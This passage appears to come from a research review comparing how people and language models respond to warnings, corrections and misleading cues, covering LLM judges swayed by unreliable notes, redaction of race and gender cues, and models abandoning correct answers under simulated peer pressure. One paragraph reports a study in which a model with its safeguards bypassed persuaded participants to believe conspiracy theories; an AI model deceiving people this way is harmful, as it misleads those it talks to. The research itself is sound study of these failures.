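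The Claude judges reversed correct verdicts slightly more often when their checking took more steps, though difficult tasks may have caused both the extra steps and the reversals. In a related test with Sonnet 4.6, telling the judge in a note that there was a fault had much more effect than asking it to check for one.

Some deference is reasonable, because a real expert might know about a requirement that the judge has missed. In the main experiment, the judges had no warning that the note was unreliable. Brown and colleagues separately tested a warning, telling Sonnet 4.6 that earlier reviews might be wrong and that it should reach its own conclusion. The share of correct verdicts that a note reversed fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts that a note corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%.

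The warning reduces both the harm from wrong notes and the benefit from correct ones, so whether it helps depends on how often the notes are right. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 items right without any notes. If a note contradicts every verdict, the judge changes some right verdicts to wrong and some wrong verdicts to right, and ends up with 80 − 14.4 + 6 = 71.6 items right without the warning and 80 − 4 + 2.4 = 78.4 with it. If a reliable reviewer sends notes only when the judge is wrong, the totals are 86 without the warning and 82.4 with it.

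### Removing the cue from the input

An operator can often avoid the problem by removing the cue before the model sees the input. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for illusions in a competition where some images contained real differences. To compare two circles surrounded by other circles, the program removed the surrounding circles, flipped one half of the picture and laid it over the other. Any difference in size then appeared as a ring.

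Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.5% with this system, which came second in the competition. The system also used prompts written for each illusion and took the majority of five answers, so the score does not isolate the effect of the altered pictures. For Müller-Lyer figures, the system relied mostly on a prompt that told the model to answer "not equal" only if the difference was dramatic. Such a prompt could fail when the difference is real but small.

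Christian and Mazor compared GPT-4.1's decisions about people with and without the person's race and gender, in 65 scenarios such as a loan application. Telling the model to ignore these details reduced its average bias towards particular groups, but moved its individual answers further from those it gave without them. The average difference rose from 3.9 to 4.6 in log-odds. When the model was asked what it would have decided without knowing the details, the difference rose to 9.2.

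The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 the answer that a second copy had produced from the scenario with race and gender removed. The model mostly adopted that answer, and the measurable bias towards particular groups disappeared. In the disputes between two parties, it followed the second copy 79% of the time, but more often when the answer favoured the user (83%) than when it did not (76%). An operator who used the second copy's answer directly would avoid this remaining bias towards the user.

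Redacting a cue works only if somebody identifies it and removes all of it. The researchers redacted the text themselves in these tests. When GPT-4.1 wrote its own requests to a second copy of itself, it sometimes left in "he" or "she".

### People and models compared

None of these studies gave people and models the same information about a cue in the same task. Sun and colleagues came closest, by also showing people some of the altered illusions. Many models kept giving the textbook answer even when the difference was well above the level people reliably noticed. But the researchers measured only whether people could see the difference, not how they responded to a warning.

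The table therefore compares results from different tasks. "Measured" means an experiment tested the point directly, and "inferred" means it follows from other evidence.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the warning? | Measured: the person making the judgement. | Measured: the model, through its prompt. |
| Does the warning last? | Inferred: yes, if the person remembers it. | Inferred: only while it stays in the prompt, unless developers retrain the model. |
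| Does the knowledge reach the process behind an illusion? | Inferred: no, because the lines still look unequal after measurement. | Inferred: unclear, because Watanabe's results have two explanations. |
| Does it reach the process behind a judgement? | Measured: partly. In the ball-drawing task, a retraction had about half the effect of equivalent new evidence. | Measured: partly. In the study by Yin and colleagues, a warning raised accuracy on invented authority from 78.8% to 90.6%. |
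| Is it over-applied? | Measured: sometimes. A general reminder about deepfakes also made people trust a real video less. | Measured: sometimes. Sun and colleagues saw GPT-5 fall from 98% to 14% on ordinary illusions. |
| Does the wording of the question matter? | Inferred: yes. People can say that two lines are equal and also that one looks longer. | Measured: yes. Watanabe found at most 13% illusion answers about physical facts and at least 71% about appearance. |
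| Can retraining change the process? | Inferred: perhaps over years, because the strength of the Müller-Lyer illusion differs between cultures. | Measured: yes for some known shortcuts, but often at a cost in average accuracy. |
| Does removing the cue help? | Measured: yes. Few people judged the official guilty when noise covered the fake confession. | Measured: yes. In the study by Christian and Mazor, answers from a copy without the cue removed measurable group bias. |

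The similarities in the table do not show that people and models make these errors through the same mechanism. A person who relies on a withdrawn claim may have forgotten the correction or be filling a gap in a story. The judge in the database example had both the expert's note and its own evidence in the same input and explicitly chose the note, so its error was in how it weighed them.

Corrections that give reasons may help both models and people more than bare contradictions. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model with its safeguards bypassed persuaded participants to believe conspiracy theories. The researchers then told participants that the model had misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted each false claim. Participants ended up believing the theories less than they had before the conversation. The rebuttals also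 gave them new reasons to doubt the theories, so this need not be over-correction.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested how four small open models respond when they are contradicted without reasons. Each model answered a question, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and then answered again. When all the peers were wrong, the models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers, compared with 15.6% when the peers were divided. When all the peers were right, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, compared with 32.7% when the peers were divided.

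Correct answers without reasons helped the models less than wrong ones harmed them. But the questions the models needed to correct were probably harder, since they had already failed them. Asking the models to reflect made them less likely to change any answer, right or wrong.

The ball-drawing task would suit a direct comparison of models and people, because researchers could present the draws to a model as text and the correct estimates would be the same for both. Repeating each round in a new conversation would also show how much a model's response to a retraction varies by chance.
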